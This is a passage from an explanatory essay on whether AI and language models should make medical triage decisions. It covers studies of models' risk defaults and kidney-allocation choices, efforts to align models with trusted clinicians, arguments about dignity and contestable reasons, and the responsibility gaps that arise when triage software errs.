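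Six models, each tested at three levels of reasoning (how much a model works through a problem before answering), had defaults that ranged from moderately to strongly in favour of safety. These defaults changed with the reasoning level as well as the model, so a hospital could alter its triage policy by changing a setting that seems to control only speed and cost.

GPT-5-mini leaned towards safety, yet the product built on it missed half the emergencies. One possible reason is that the recovered ratio depends on the model's own probabilities, and Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated, meaning they didn't match how often emergencies occurred. A model with poorly calibrated probabilities can fail even if its medical knowledge is good and its priorities are defensible. Suppose it gives every true emergency a 7% chance and everyone else 2%. It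 ranks patients perfectly, and its cost ratio might be a cautious 10, which sets the threshold for referral at 9.1%. Because 7% is below that threshold, it refers nobody.

To remedy this, the researchers propose setting the threshold from experience. Clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and state the ratio they want, and software finds the cut-off on that model's scale that comes closest to producing that ratio. In the example, a cut-off of 5% would catch every emergency. The method works only while the relation between the model's estimates and real outcomes stays the same, and a new disease could change it.

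Telling a model the ratio is simpler, but the results vary by model. The team tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models did so only with reasoning switched on; without it, their thresholds hardly moved. The thresholds of Anthropic's Claude models always shifted in the right direction but not far enough, especially at the extremes. A hospital that asked a Claude model for a ratio of 100 would get a less extreme one, and would find out only by running this kind of test.

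Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, report that OpenEvidence, a tool made for doctors, erred in the opposite direction from ChatGPT Health. These tendencies may not be specific to medicine. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, gave six models and 100 people three tasks: flying a drone in uncertain wind, triaging patients and investing money. Five of the six models kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. The models also covered a narrower range of risk attitudes than the people, so hospitals that replaced their triage officers with a few popular models might lose some of the variety in human judgement.

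Some models may not have a stable set of priorities. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) asked three models to compare patients in pairs and looked for circles, in which a model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. Any ranking made from a circle is partly arbitrary. They also reran the whole procedure to check whether each model produced the same ranking. Llama was best at avoiding circles and Qwen was best at repeating its rankings, so a hospital that tested for only one kind of consistency could pick the wrong model.

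### Two studies of who gets the kidney

Unlike the experiments on emergency referral, two studies by overlapping teams at Pennsylvania State University required a model to choose between invented patients who needed the same kidney. Their results seem at first to contradict each other.

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, tested nine models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They described each patient by age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and compared the models' choices with those of people who answered the same questions. When patients differed in only one respect, the models generally favoured the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. They were less predictable about dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer.

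Larger differences appeared when the considerations conflicted. A second experiment replaced dependents with general health. People tended to put age first but made exceptions. For example, they might choose a 70-year-old over a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Few ethics committees would write a rule like these, which let one fact outweigh everything else.

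The researchers then added the option of flipping a coin. People used it across most cases, while the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference. A triage team reading one of these models' answers would have seen a firm recommendation in cases that divided the public.

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, found almost the reverse. They tested 19 versions of 12 mostly newer models, running seven of the models both with and without reasoning. This time the two patients were identical except that Patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. B's doctor expected B to recover as well and live as long as Patient A. About 68% of people gave the kidney to A, 3% gave it to B and the rest chose at random. The models chose at random 83% of the time.

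The models did so even though they rated B highly responsible for the habit, at an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as people's 4.42. But the models agreed much more strongly that it would be unfair to allocate the kidney on that basis, at 5.6 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.9 for people. The researchers also examined explanations from five models. When a model rated B highly responsible but still chose at random, its explanation nearly always mentioned B's responsibility and gave fairness as the reason for disregarding it. The exact share is uncertain because the explanations were sorted by keyword search.

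| | Study with older models | Study with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
| How the patients differ | Age, drinking and dependents | Only a past unhealthy habit |
| Effect of the habit on survival | Not stated | None |
| Random option | "Flip a coin" | "Decide randomly" |
| What most people did | Favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers | Favoured the less culpable patient |
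| What most models did | Picked a patient, almost never the coin | Chose at random |

The wording of the random option explains little of the difference between the two studies. When Hosseini and colleagues changed "decide randomly" to "flip a coin" for five of their models, the share choosing it fell only from 79% to 74%. They attribute the difference to the patients. Age and general health are widely accepted reasons to prefer one patient, so the models in the earlier study had a basis for choosing. In the later study the only basis was blame, and most models declined to use it.

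That explanation fits the role of drinking, which strongly influenced many models' choices in the first study but had almost no effect in the second. A model could treat heavy drinking as a sign that the transplant is more likely to fail, and ignore it once the doctor says it won't matter. But only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, so the newer models' training may account for some of the change. Running the old questions on the new models, and the new questions on the old ones, would help separate the two causes.

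The preference for chance was also weaker when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation, instead of asking a series of similar questions in one conversation as they did in the main experiment. The share choosing at random fell from 83% to 64%. Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose Patient A, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to Patient B, the one with the bad habit, about 20% of the time.

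A hospital that relied on a model's default rule would have trouble learning what that rule was. Tests with patients of different ages could suggest that the model always picks someone, while tests with patients who have the same prognosis could suggest that it recommends a lottery. Even if both findings were accurate, they wouldn't show what the model does with a 40-year-old smoker and a 60-year-old who never smoked. The rule could also change when the supplier replaced the model, without anyone at the hospital deciding to change it.

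A sentence of context can change a recommendation as well. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) describes a demonstration in which Isaac Kohane, a professor at Harvard Medical School, gave GPT-4 the case of a short boy with low growth hormone and no clear cause. GPT-4 recommended treatment when asked to answer as a children's hormone specialist, but gave a scientific-sounding case for refusing it when asked to answer as an insurance company's representative. Whoever writes the instructions can therefore choose the values behind a recommendation, and the patient and doctor might never see those instructions.

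### Building a machine that decides like a trusted person

If a model's own values are unreliable, its developers could try to give it the values of people we already trust with these decisions. In the Moment, another DARPA programme, attempts this for battlefield triage. *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the programme's aim as building algorithms that share the key decision-making attributes of trusted humans. The programme also seeks to calculate an alignment score for how closely a machine matches a particular person. According to DARPA's *When Should Machines Decide*, the algorithms are meant to earn enough trust to make decisions independently, rather than just support human decisions.

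*ALIGN* (2025) shows how such matching can work. Its developers use prompts to steer a language model on six attributes for medical triage: focus on protocol, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care, utilitarianism and moral desert, the idea that people should get what they deserve. In one test case, a thief has worse injuries than another casualty, and the model without any such setting treated the thief first for that reason. A user can also set the model to weigh moral desert heavily, so anyone with access can change whether it prioritizes patients by need or by merit.

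DARPA (2022) planned for its In the Moment programme to spend two years on triage in small military units, then 18 months on mass-casualty events, which are much closer to a health emergency. But *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), from Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes the second phase as an extension to cybersecurity, so DARPA seems to have changed the plan.

The results published so far come largely from the contractors. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* claims that its systems matched human decision-makers on several attributes, outperformed unaligned models and earned higher trust ratings. Turek explains that the programme set out to test whether alignment makes people more willing to delegate. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a presentation by McVay, a researcher at the contractor CACI, reports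 that alignment predicts trust and that alignment on several attributes at once predicts delegation. The team also ran a validation in virtual reality.

Those findings are plausible, but they don't show that people should hand over a decision, only whether they would. Most of us trust people who think as we do. A medic who believed that thieves should wait for treatment would presumably trust a machine that made them wait, and the alignment score would be high. To justify delegation, the programme would also have to show that the people it copies make good decisions.

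Kohane's Human Values Project starts from the observation that clinicians disagree. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), Kohane asked three models which of two invented patients a doctor should see first, for 200 pairs, and compared their choices with his own. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.17 to 0.23 overall and 0.01 to 0.11 on the pairs he considered hard. If both choices were equally common, the overall scores would mean agreeing with him in about 60% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

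He then gave the models 100 of his decisions as examples. GPT-4o's answers became more consistent and closer to his choices, while Claude's moved further from his choices and from its own earlier answers. In another test, he changed one part of his standard, giving priority to anyone with eye pain, and the ranking of the models changed a lot. So the model that best matches one doctor may poorly match a colleague who differs on one point. The experiment used one doctor's opinions as its standard and concerned ordinary appointments, so low agreement doesn't prove that the models chose badly.

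The project extends this approach to many communities. Mount Sinai's *A Thoughtful Way to Adopt AI in Health Care* describes it as an international initiative led by Harvard Medical School. The project aims to compare models' decisions with those of people in places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and to find out whether developers can adjust the models to local clinical values. The comparison would at least show people which values a model's decisions reflect before a hospital relies on it. Kohane also wants models that flag when an individual's needs don't fit the general policy, which would help patients whom a single average rule treats badly.

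### Is human judgement the right target?

When people disagree, a model can match human judgement in more than one way. In the kidney study, about 68% of people favoured the patient who had never smoked, 3% favoured the former smoker and 29% chose at random. Suppose a hospital faces that choice 100 times. A model that follows the majority gives all 100 kidneys to the patients who never smoked. A model that copies the spread of opinion, with the random choices split evenly, gives them about 82 and the former smokers about 18. The choice of model therefore decides who gets a life-saving kidney in about 18 cases.

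Dickerson and colleagues argue that a good match should include people's disagreement and hesitation as well as the majority view. This makes sense because a model that always gives the majority's answer makes a disputed choice look settled. But if a model copies the spread of opinion and decides alone, whether a former smoker lives would depend on whose opinion it happened to reproduce that day. Patients already face a similar problem when their treatment depends on which doctor is on duty, and consistent rules were supposed to end that.

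Copying people's decisions is also technically difficult. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. Training raised the share of choices that the best model, Qwen-3-14B, predicted correctly from 58% to 77%. A decision tree, a simple model that follows a short series of yes-or-no questions, did about as well, and anyone could read its rule. When flipping a coin was included as an option, the trained models started choosing it, but more than 60% of their coin flips came where the person had made a definite choice. They also missed over 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped a coin.

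A more basic objection is that people may judge patients by things that shouldn't count. In the later kidney study, both patients would benefit equally, so only blame could explain the majority's preference for Patient A. New York's and California's ventilator rules count organ failure and chronic illness, but not how a patient became ill. In a pandemic, a machine trained to copy public opinion might move patients down the list for refusing a vaccine, even where the official rules don't include that as a factor.

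There is a serious argument for counting a patient's responsibility for their illness. When two people need one kidney and only one of them took a known risk, it can seem unfair for the careful one to bear half of the danger. Many people feel this strongly, and a public health service that ignored them might lose their support. But the argument depends on the person having known about the risk, and the models' answers fit that condition better than people's did. People's average rating of Patient B's fault changed by only 0.6 points on the seven-point scale depending on whether B knew that the habit could damage the kidneys or had no means of finding out. The models' rating fell by 2.4 points, from 3.8 to 1.4, when B could not have known.

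Ranking patients by how much they are to blame for their illness would also work badly in an emergency. A triage officer with a few minutes can't establish why somebody started drinking or what they knew at the time, and patients will stop answering truthfully if they expect the truth to lower their priority. The models tend to choose a lottery between equally promising patients, which is closer to the official rules than the public's preference is. This doesn't justify trusting the models' defaults, because nobody made it a policy for them to match the rules, and the next version may not.

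A hospital that wants an AI system to apply particular values would do better to write them down, as a cost ratio for ordinary triage and as a rule for choosing between patients in a shortage. Who should set that rule is a matter of public consent. An LLM could then estimate each patient's chances and a short, readable program could apply the rule, so the hospital wouldn't have to rely on the model to follow instructions faithfully. Where a hospital relies on instructions, Yamin and colleagues recommend stating the priorities in plain language and testing the model with a range of priorities. If nobody has stated any, they think the system should ask, or use a published default that favours safety.

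People's reactions would still help find mistakes in the rule, such as the cancer fault in the British liver score. If people object to a ranking because a former smoker came first, the people who wrote the rule should listen to their reasons but may decide to keep it.

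## Is it wrong for a machine to decide, even if it decides well?

Suppose a hospital's triage system forecasts survival accurately for every group of patients and applies a rule written by people with the proper authority. Many people would still object to letting it refuse someone a ventilator. Some would say a patient deserves a decision from somebody who understands what death is. Others would say software treats her as a type of patient rather than as an individual, or that her family should get reasons they can challenge. If any of these objections is an absolute bar, the system's accuracy is irrelevant, but if they only set conditions, hospitals that met those conditions could use the system.

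### Dignity, from the battlefield to the hospital

The dignity argument has four steps:

1. Whoever allocates a scarce ventilator decides whether a patient lives.
2. Respect for her dignity requires that whoever decides this can grasp what her death would mean.
3. A machine can't grasp it.
4. So a hospital that lets a machine decide violates her dignity, even if the machine chooses well.

The argument comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Heyns (2017), in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, asks whether such weapons could obey the laws of war, and whether anyone should use them even if they could. He thinks no one should unless people keep meaningful control. Lawfare quotes his view that a machine "cannot fathom the significance" of killing a human being. Sharkey (2019), in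 *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, summarises his further objection that the target becomes an object to destroy and has no chance to appeal to the enemy's humanity.

*On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* notes that people might want human control over the distribution of medical resources for similar reasons. It says that on most accounts of dignity, a human has to be the last link in the chain that leads to a death.

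Most people would grant that today's software doesn't understand death, but it is harder to show that this violates anyone's dignity. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whose criticisms Sharkey discusses, ties dignity to a few basic rights, including the rights not to be severely humiliated, not to be used merely as a means to other people's ends, and to receive support in severe need. A hospital that refuses a dying patient a ventilator may conflict with the last of these rights, but this is true whether a doctor or a computer makes the choice.

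In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Pop asks what campaigners mean when they say that autonomous weapons violate dignity. If they mean that the weapons destroy a person's ability to choose for herself, any lethal force does that. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, adds that supporters of a ban haven't agreed on a feature that all these weapons share, that is unique to them, and that always violates dignity. Kahn prefers restrictions to a ban. Sharkey supports a ban but advises campaigners not to rely on dignity alone.

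Hospitals already use methods that involve no understanding of death, such as SOFA cut-offs. New York and California both planned to draw lots among patients in the same priority group, and few people think the losers would suffer an indignity. A defender of the argument could reply that people chose the lottery knowing that some patients would die because of it. That is fair, but people can adopt a triage program with the same knowledge. The argument then requires human understanding when a hospital adopts its rule, not every time the rule is applied. Managers who bought a triage product without asking which patients would be refused care would fail that requirement.

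The comparison with weapons also fails because a weapon attacks, while triage withholds a rescue. A soldier who holds fire spares the target, perhaps without condemning anyone else. If a triage team refuses to choose, a ventilator goes unused and one more patient dies, and if a triage officer takes pity on one patient, another loses the ventilator. New York's triage officer never meets the patients, so no one can defend using a person there by appealing to the officer's humanity.

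The comparison is closer when a team takes a ventilator away from a patient who might survive on it. The patient then dies because of what the staff did. Many ethicists see no moral difference between withdrawing a treatment and never starting it, but doctors and families often feel there is one.

### What German judges have said about dignity

In *Triage 4.0*, Helbing, Beschorner and colleagues (2021) ask whether data-driven medicine is still compatible with the constitution. Germany is a good place to look for an answer because its constitution makes human dignity inviolable and its highest court has ruled on both killing and triage.

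In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, even though the law left the order to a human being. Huq (2020) recounts in *A Right to a Human Decision* that the court objected to treating people as objects and taking away their rights.

In 2021, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a complaint from people with severe disabilities that nothing protected them if intensive care ran short. It held that the legislature had failed in its duty to protect them. The court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 December 2021* (2021) says that such a duty can arise when people face targeted exclusion that amounts to an attack on human dignity. A triage law followed, but in November 2025 the court declared it void because it infringed the occupational freedom of health workers, according to the Library of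 Congress' *Germany* (2025). The law firm Heuking (2025) adds that the federal government had lacked the power to make those rules.

An essay on Verfassungsblog (2020), a constitutional law site, argues that the state would violate dignity if it made hospitals maximise life expectancy, for example by preferring a 20-year-old to a 60-year-old. The essay says this would treat life as a commodity that can be added up. *Human rights and COVID-19 triage* takes the milder view that equal dignity limits how hospitals may try to save more lives but doesn't forbid triage.

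All of these arguments restrict which factors a triage rule may use. A doctor who put disabled people last would violate the same restriction as a computer that did. Ferrara (2023) goes further in *The Ethical Triage Dilemma*, arguing that no triage criteria can avoid violating human dignity. If that is right, replacing the machine with a committee wouldn't prevent the violation.

Human attention can also be humiliating. Huq points out that people may prefer an impersonal decision to having a powerful stranger judge their flaws. The Oregon doctor presumably understood what death was, but still asked a disabled woman to sign away care because of her "low quality of life."

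Still, many patients feel that machines demean them. *Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) compared how people perceive human and AI decisions about diagnosis and about medical resources. According to The Medical Republic's *Dignity over data*, Formosa said that people see AI as dehumanising even when the outcome is identical. But Macquarie University's *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?* reports signs that people worried less when the decision was about resources. In *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024), people credited human staff with agency and emotion, and computers with a better ability to avoid bias and error.

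Feeling demeaned is a real harm, though a much smaller one than dying, and a hospital can reduce it by having a person break the news. That person's job would be hard under any system. Triage experts quoted by BioEdge (2025) say it is "unbearably difficult" for families not to read a classification as a judgement on the worth of a life.

### Treating a patient as one of a type

*Ethics of artificial intelligence in embryo assessment* describes a worry that treating people as data points violates the principle that "every person counts". Applied to triage, the argument is that a hospital should judge each patient on facts about her, and that using a model means judging her on how similar patients fared, which fails to consider her as an individual.

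But any forecast of a patient's survival has to rely on earlier patients, because she hasn't yet recovered or died. A doctor who gives her a 60% chance is drawing on them too, from memory instead of a database. A model can also take account of what is particular about her, using hundreds of facts, far more than New York's colour groups do.

Huq uses a laptop to show when statistics do fall short. Its screensaver is blue 90% of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because it usually is, while a friend walking past believes it because she sees it. If the screen isn't blue, the owner was just unlucky, but there may be something wrong with the friend's eyesight. Only the friend's belief depends on what the screen actually shows.

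That difference matters when officials hold people responsible for past conduct, because someone who will be penalized for what people like her usually do has no reason to behave better. The difference matters much less for a forecast. New York's and California's ventilator rules don't assign blame, so this objection hardly applies to them. It would apply to a system that ranked patients by responsibility for their illness and guessed from a patient's age and address that she had probably smoked.

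People can also be denied help because a model lacks a relevant fact or has a wrong one. Huq retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because of an error in an automated background check. She got help only because one conscientious person looked into it. The patient who has never been able to speak, and whose SOFA score is therefore misleading, could lose a ventilator in a similar way.

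Huq thinks such stories are misleading on their own. If people can appeal to a human, those who were correctly refused will appeal too, and reviewers won't always be able to tell the difference. People with more money or education may be more likely to appeal. An appeal that wrongly succeeds in a welfare office can divert money from someone who needs it, while in triage it takes a ventilator from a patient with a better chance of survival. Huq argues that it would usually be better to repair the model for everyone.

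Repairing a model takes time, though, and the patient who can't speak may have only hours. California allows appeals against a wrong score but not against the policy, which would be a sensible compromise for a machine too. Under that rule, individual consideration requires a quick way to correct the facts, but not a person to reconsider every case from scratch.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

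Article 22 of the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that where the law allows such a decision, people can ask for human intervention, give their views and contest the result. *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR’s right* finds that neither the EU nor the Council of Europe explicitly recognises such a right for medical decisions. A proposed EU charter of digital patients' rights would create one, according to *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation*.

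Huq found no justification for a general right to a human decision in accuracy, in people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, in how the state ought to act, or in effects on society. His main concern is that adding a human can add more errors than it removes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court freed federal judges from binding sentencing guidelines, which were in effect a simple algorithm, and in some places the differences between judges' sentences then almost doubled. Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade in time.

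In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the assumption behind arguments like this, that people decide so badly that machines will be an improvement. They say decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq accepts part of this. He thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical component, now and for the foreseeable future. The choice between saving the most lives and saving the most life-years is plainly ethical, so his argument supports software that predicts survival and applies a rule that people wrote, but not asking an LLM who should live.

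Huq also admits that he cannot fully answer the claim that a state earns its citizens' allegiance partly by letting them take part in decisions about them. That claim is more persuasive for courtrooms than for crisis triage, where the patient may be unconscious and the officer works from a chart.

Shany (2023) identifies three things that have justified new human rights: moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A right to a human triage decision has moral appeal and might attract support, but its advocates would need to work out how to apply it. If two patients need the same ventilator, one may ask for a human decision while the other prefers the machine. Only one process can choose between them, so one patient must accept a method she did not want.

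This problem seldom arises in ordinary care. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* says that patients should be able to decline AI where feasible, but that refusal is meaningful only if a clinically reasonable alternative exists. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* considers patients' claims to refuse weaker when a hospital would have to keep parallel staff or systems to meet them. During a shortage, a hospital would have to give human decisions to all the competing patients or to none, which is a policy choice that individual patients can't make by opting out.

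### Reasons that a family can contest

The demand for reasons rests on the widely shared idea that a hospital that refuses someone life-saving care should be able to justify the refusal to them or their family. They can assess the justification only if they get reasons they can check and dispute. If a machine can't give such reasons, the argument goes, the hospital shouldn't let it refuse care.

European law gives people a limited right to an explanation of automated decisions. The GDPR entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but mentions an explanation of the particular decision only in its preamble. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further for listed high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage. People seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

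People often make decisions without giving reasons, too. An exhausted doctor with no triage committee to consult may never write down why one patient got the bed, and Huq notes that the US Supreme Court turns down appeals without explaining why. In a lottery, a patient misses out only because they lost the draw, and families can accept this because they can understand why the hospital held one. A hospital could similarly justify using a machine by explaining what the machine takes into account and how many lives it saved in tests, even if nobody can explain a particular result.

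A written explanation does not guarantee that anyone reasoned about the case. Nevada planned to have AI draft rulings on unemployment benefits, including the analysis of each claim, for a human referee to review and sign. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the aim was to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. An LLM could just as easily write a fluent paragraph for every patient refused care, but that paragraph might have nothing to do with how the patients were ranked.

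*Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes letting people test the system. Suppose a hospital gives ventilators to patients who score at least 0.80, and a man scores 0.73. His daughter says that his kidneys have worked poorly but steadily for years, whereas his record shows sudden failure. Staff correct the entry and run the program again. If his score rises to 0.82, he gets the ventilator. If it rises only to 0.75, she knows that the mistake didn't change the outcome. She couldn't ask a doctor to repeat an overall judgement with one fact changed and be sure that nothing else had shifted. The test doesn't show whether the model weighs kidney function correctly, but it gives her much of what she needs to contest the decision, without the hospital having to reveal the program's code.

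### Ten more lives and no explanation

In the earlier example, a hospital has 50 ventilators for 100 patients, half of whom could survive. Using a points score that anyone can check would save 33 people. Using a machine would save 43, but nobody, including its developers, could explain its choices. On the earlier assumptions, the machine would need an AUC of about 0.94 to do this, far above the British 4C score's 0.77, so the example favors the machine.

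A milder version of this choice has already arisen. *Covid-19 triage in the emergency department 2.0* compared a triage rule suggested as a guideline in Germany with a data-based revision of that rule and with black-box AI models. The revision outperformed the original, and the black-box models outperformed both.

The machine wouldn't simply add ten survivors to the original 33. If the two methods make their mistakes independently, the 50 patients who could survive divide roughly as follows:

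| | Machine gives a ventilator | Machine refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Points score gives a ventilator | 28 live under either method | 5 live only under the points score |
| Points score refuses | 15 live only under the machine | 2 die under either method |

If dignity absolutely ruled out using the machine, the hospital would have to let the fifteen die, even though it could run both methods and list the patients whom only the machine would treat. Yet the points score it would use instead understands death no better than the machine does.

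The dignity argument doesn't rule out letting software decide who first gets a ventilator. A defender could answer that saving fifteen people can't excuse wronging five, because rights can't be added up and traded off. But that matters only if the machine wrongs the five, who had no better claim to a ventilator than the fifteen. They were entitled to a fair procedure, and if a lottery can be fair, a machine's choice isn't unfair merely because the machine doesn't understand death. Dignity does absolutely forbid any rule that excludes people for being disabled, whether a person or a machine applies it.

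A machine whose decisions are unexplained could break that limit without anyone knowing. The example assumes that the machine is unbiased, but a real hospital must test such a machine thoroughly before using it. The objection about individual treatment adds only the requirement that factual errors be corrected quickly. It doesn't support the points score, which considers less about each patient.

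The families of the five would have the strongest complaint. They could check the data and rerun the program, but never learn why it weighed the facts as it did. They would also want somebody to answer for the decision, and an explanation alone wouldn't give them that. If the hospital kept the points score, the families of the fifteen would get a clear reason, but a poor one, because the score predicted survival poorly. An explanation has some value, but it is hard to believe that it justifies losing ten more lives in every hundred.

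If the machine saved only one more life per hundred, the hospital could reasonably keep the points score. An advantage that small might disappear when a new disease arrived, and staff can see why an open score is going wrong and change it. So the right to reasons should be weighed against the number of lives at stake and how certain that number is.

Withdrawing ventilators calls for more caution because the comparison with weapons is closest there. Software can't take out a breathing tube, so a staff member would have to carry out its decision on a patient who might have recovered. A hospital could reasonably insist that a doctor examine her, agree to the withdrawal and tell her family, even if this sometimes kept a ventilator from a patient with a better chance. But before adopting the rule, it should estimate how many more patients would die as a result.

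## Who answers for a wrong decision?

A family that loses someone to a machine's mistake will want a person or an organisation to answer for it. Answering can mean explaining what happened, accepting blame, paying compensation or making sure it doesn't happen again. These duties may fall to different people, or to nobody.

Ruth, an invented patient, is 61 and has pneumonia from a new virus. A small rural hospital has transferred her to a city hospital, where she and a man named Daniel both need the last free ventilator. The city hospital's software estimates that Ruth would have a 45% chance of surviving with the ventilator and Daniel would have a 55% chance. The rule is to save the most lives, so the software assigns the ventilator to Daniel. The triage officer doesn't object within ten minutes, so the assignment takes effect, and Ruth dies that night.

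Three months later, an audit finds a mistake. The software retrains itself every night on the outcomes of recent patients. Early in the outbreak, rural hospitals transferred people only when they were close to death, and most of them died, so the software began to lower its survival estimate for anyone who arrived by transfer. By the time Ruth fell ill, rural hospitals were short of staff and sending patients much earlier. Without the penalty for her transfer, her estimate would have been 70%. Suppose she would have lived, although no real audit could establish that.

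### What each party controlled and knew

The developer chose the facts the software uses and designed it to retrain every night. Its engineers tested it on thousands of past patients and warned buyers that the estimates could become less reliable if the mix of patients changed. They knew that a transfer affected the estimate, but they couldn't see the hospital's live data, so they didn't know that rural hospitals had begun sending healthier patients.

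The hospital's managers switched the software on and decided that its choices would become final after ten minutes. The managers knew the pattern of transfers had changed, because their staff arranged them, but they didn't know that the software took transfers into account.

The triage officer could have stopped the decision. She saw two case numbers and two percentages, with nothing to suggest that either was wrong. She had never met Ruth, and other cases were waiting.

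The health ministry wrote the rule, approved the software and told hospitals to use it in a declared crisis. It knew how accurate the software had been before the outbreak. It could have required someone to compare the predictions with outcomes every week, but it didn't.

The hospital knew one of the two facts needed to expose the mistake, and the developer knew the other. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) points out that bureaucracies and companies produced situations like this long before AI. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Software adds to the problem by involving more organisations and making the reasons for a result harder to see.

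### Why a learning machine makes blame harder

A responsibility gap is a harm caused by a machine for which no person can fairly be held responsible. Matthias (2004) introduced the idea in *The responsibility gap*, starting from the common view that people are responsible for something only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose what to do about them.

With ordinary machines, the operating instructions show who had control. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode. Matthias argues that this division of responsibility fails for a machine that keeps learning after its sale, because the maker can't predict what it will do and the user can't learn it from a manual.

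One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, though this meant more false alarms, and Matthias thinks they did the best they could. Requiring an expert to check every result would defeat the program's purpose, since it is meant for places that don't have one. Triage software has no similarly safe way to err, because if it overestimates one patient's chances, someone else may lose a ventilator.

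*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) reaches a similar conclusion about weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering. The programmers may have warned the army that it could attack the wrong targets, and they can't control what it chooses after learning from experience. The commanding officer ordered it into action but didn't choose the target. The machine can't be responsible either, because being responsible means it must be possible to punish you, and a machine can't suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to fully control but don't understand enough to be responsible for what they do.

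Sparrow concludes that armies shouldn't use these weapons because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. He says grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Ruth's family could demand the same of a hospital.

But Sparrow's argument applies less clearly to triage software than Matthias's does, because Sparrow has in mind machines that choose their own targets for their own reasons. He accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order takes on the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place. Ruth's software had no aims of its own. The ministry set its goal, and the hospital switched it on knowing that some estimates would be wrong. By that comparison, the hospital and the ministry took on the risk of those errors.

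### Five gaps in one case

There are several kinds of responsibility, and a case can have gaps in some but not others. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) reports five kinds of gap from a European Commission expert group's study of driverless vehicles. Three concern harm that has already happened, and two concern preventing future harm.

| Gap | What is missing | In Ruth's case |
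|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Someone to give a public account of the harm | Open until the audit, since nobody could explain the 45% |
| Culpability | Someone to blame | Open if everyone took reasonable care |
| Compensation | Someone to pay | Depends on the law where she died |
| Obligation | Someone with a duty to prevent or reduce the harm | Open, since nobody had to check the predictions against outcomes |
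| Virtue | People disposed to take responsibility for what the machine does | Open if each party says that it followed the rules |

Closing one gap can leave the others open. The audit gives Ruth's family an explanation, but it doesn't compensate them or show that anyone deserves blame. An insurer could pay them without anybody finding out what went wrong.

The obligation gap caused most of the harm here. Someone required to compare predictions with outcomes would probably have noticed that transferred patients survived more often than the software predicted. A culpability gap after one death can also contribute to later deaths. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that people who design and run a system have less reason to make it safe when they can regularly escape blame.

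### Is there really a gap?

Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that the technology creates a responsibility gap. As Danaher summarises the argument, if we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap; if we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame either, then nobody deserves blame and it is a mistake to demand a culprit.

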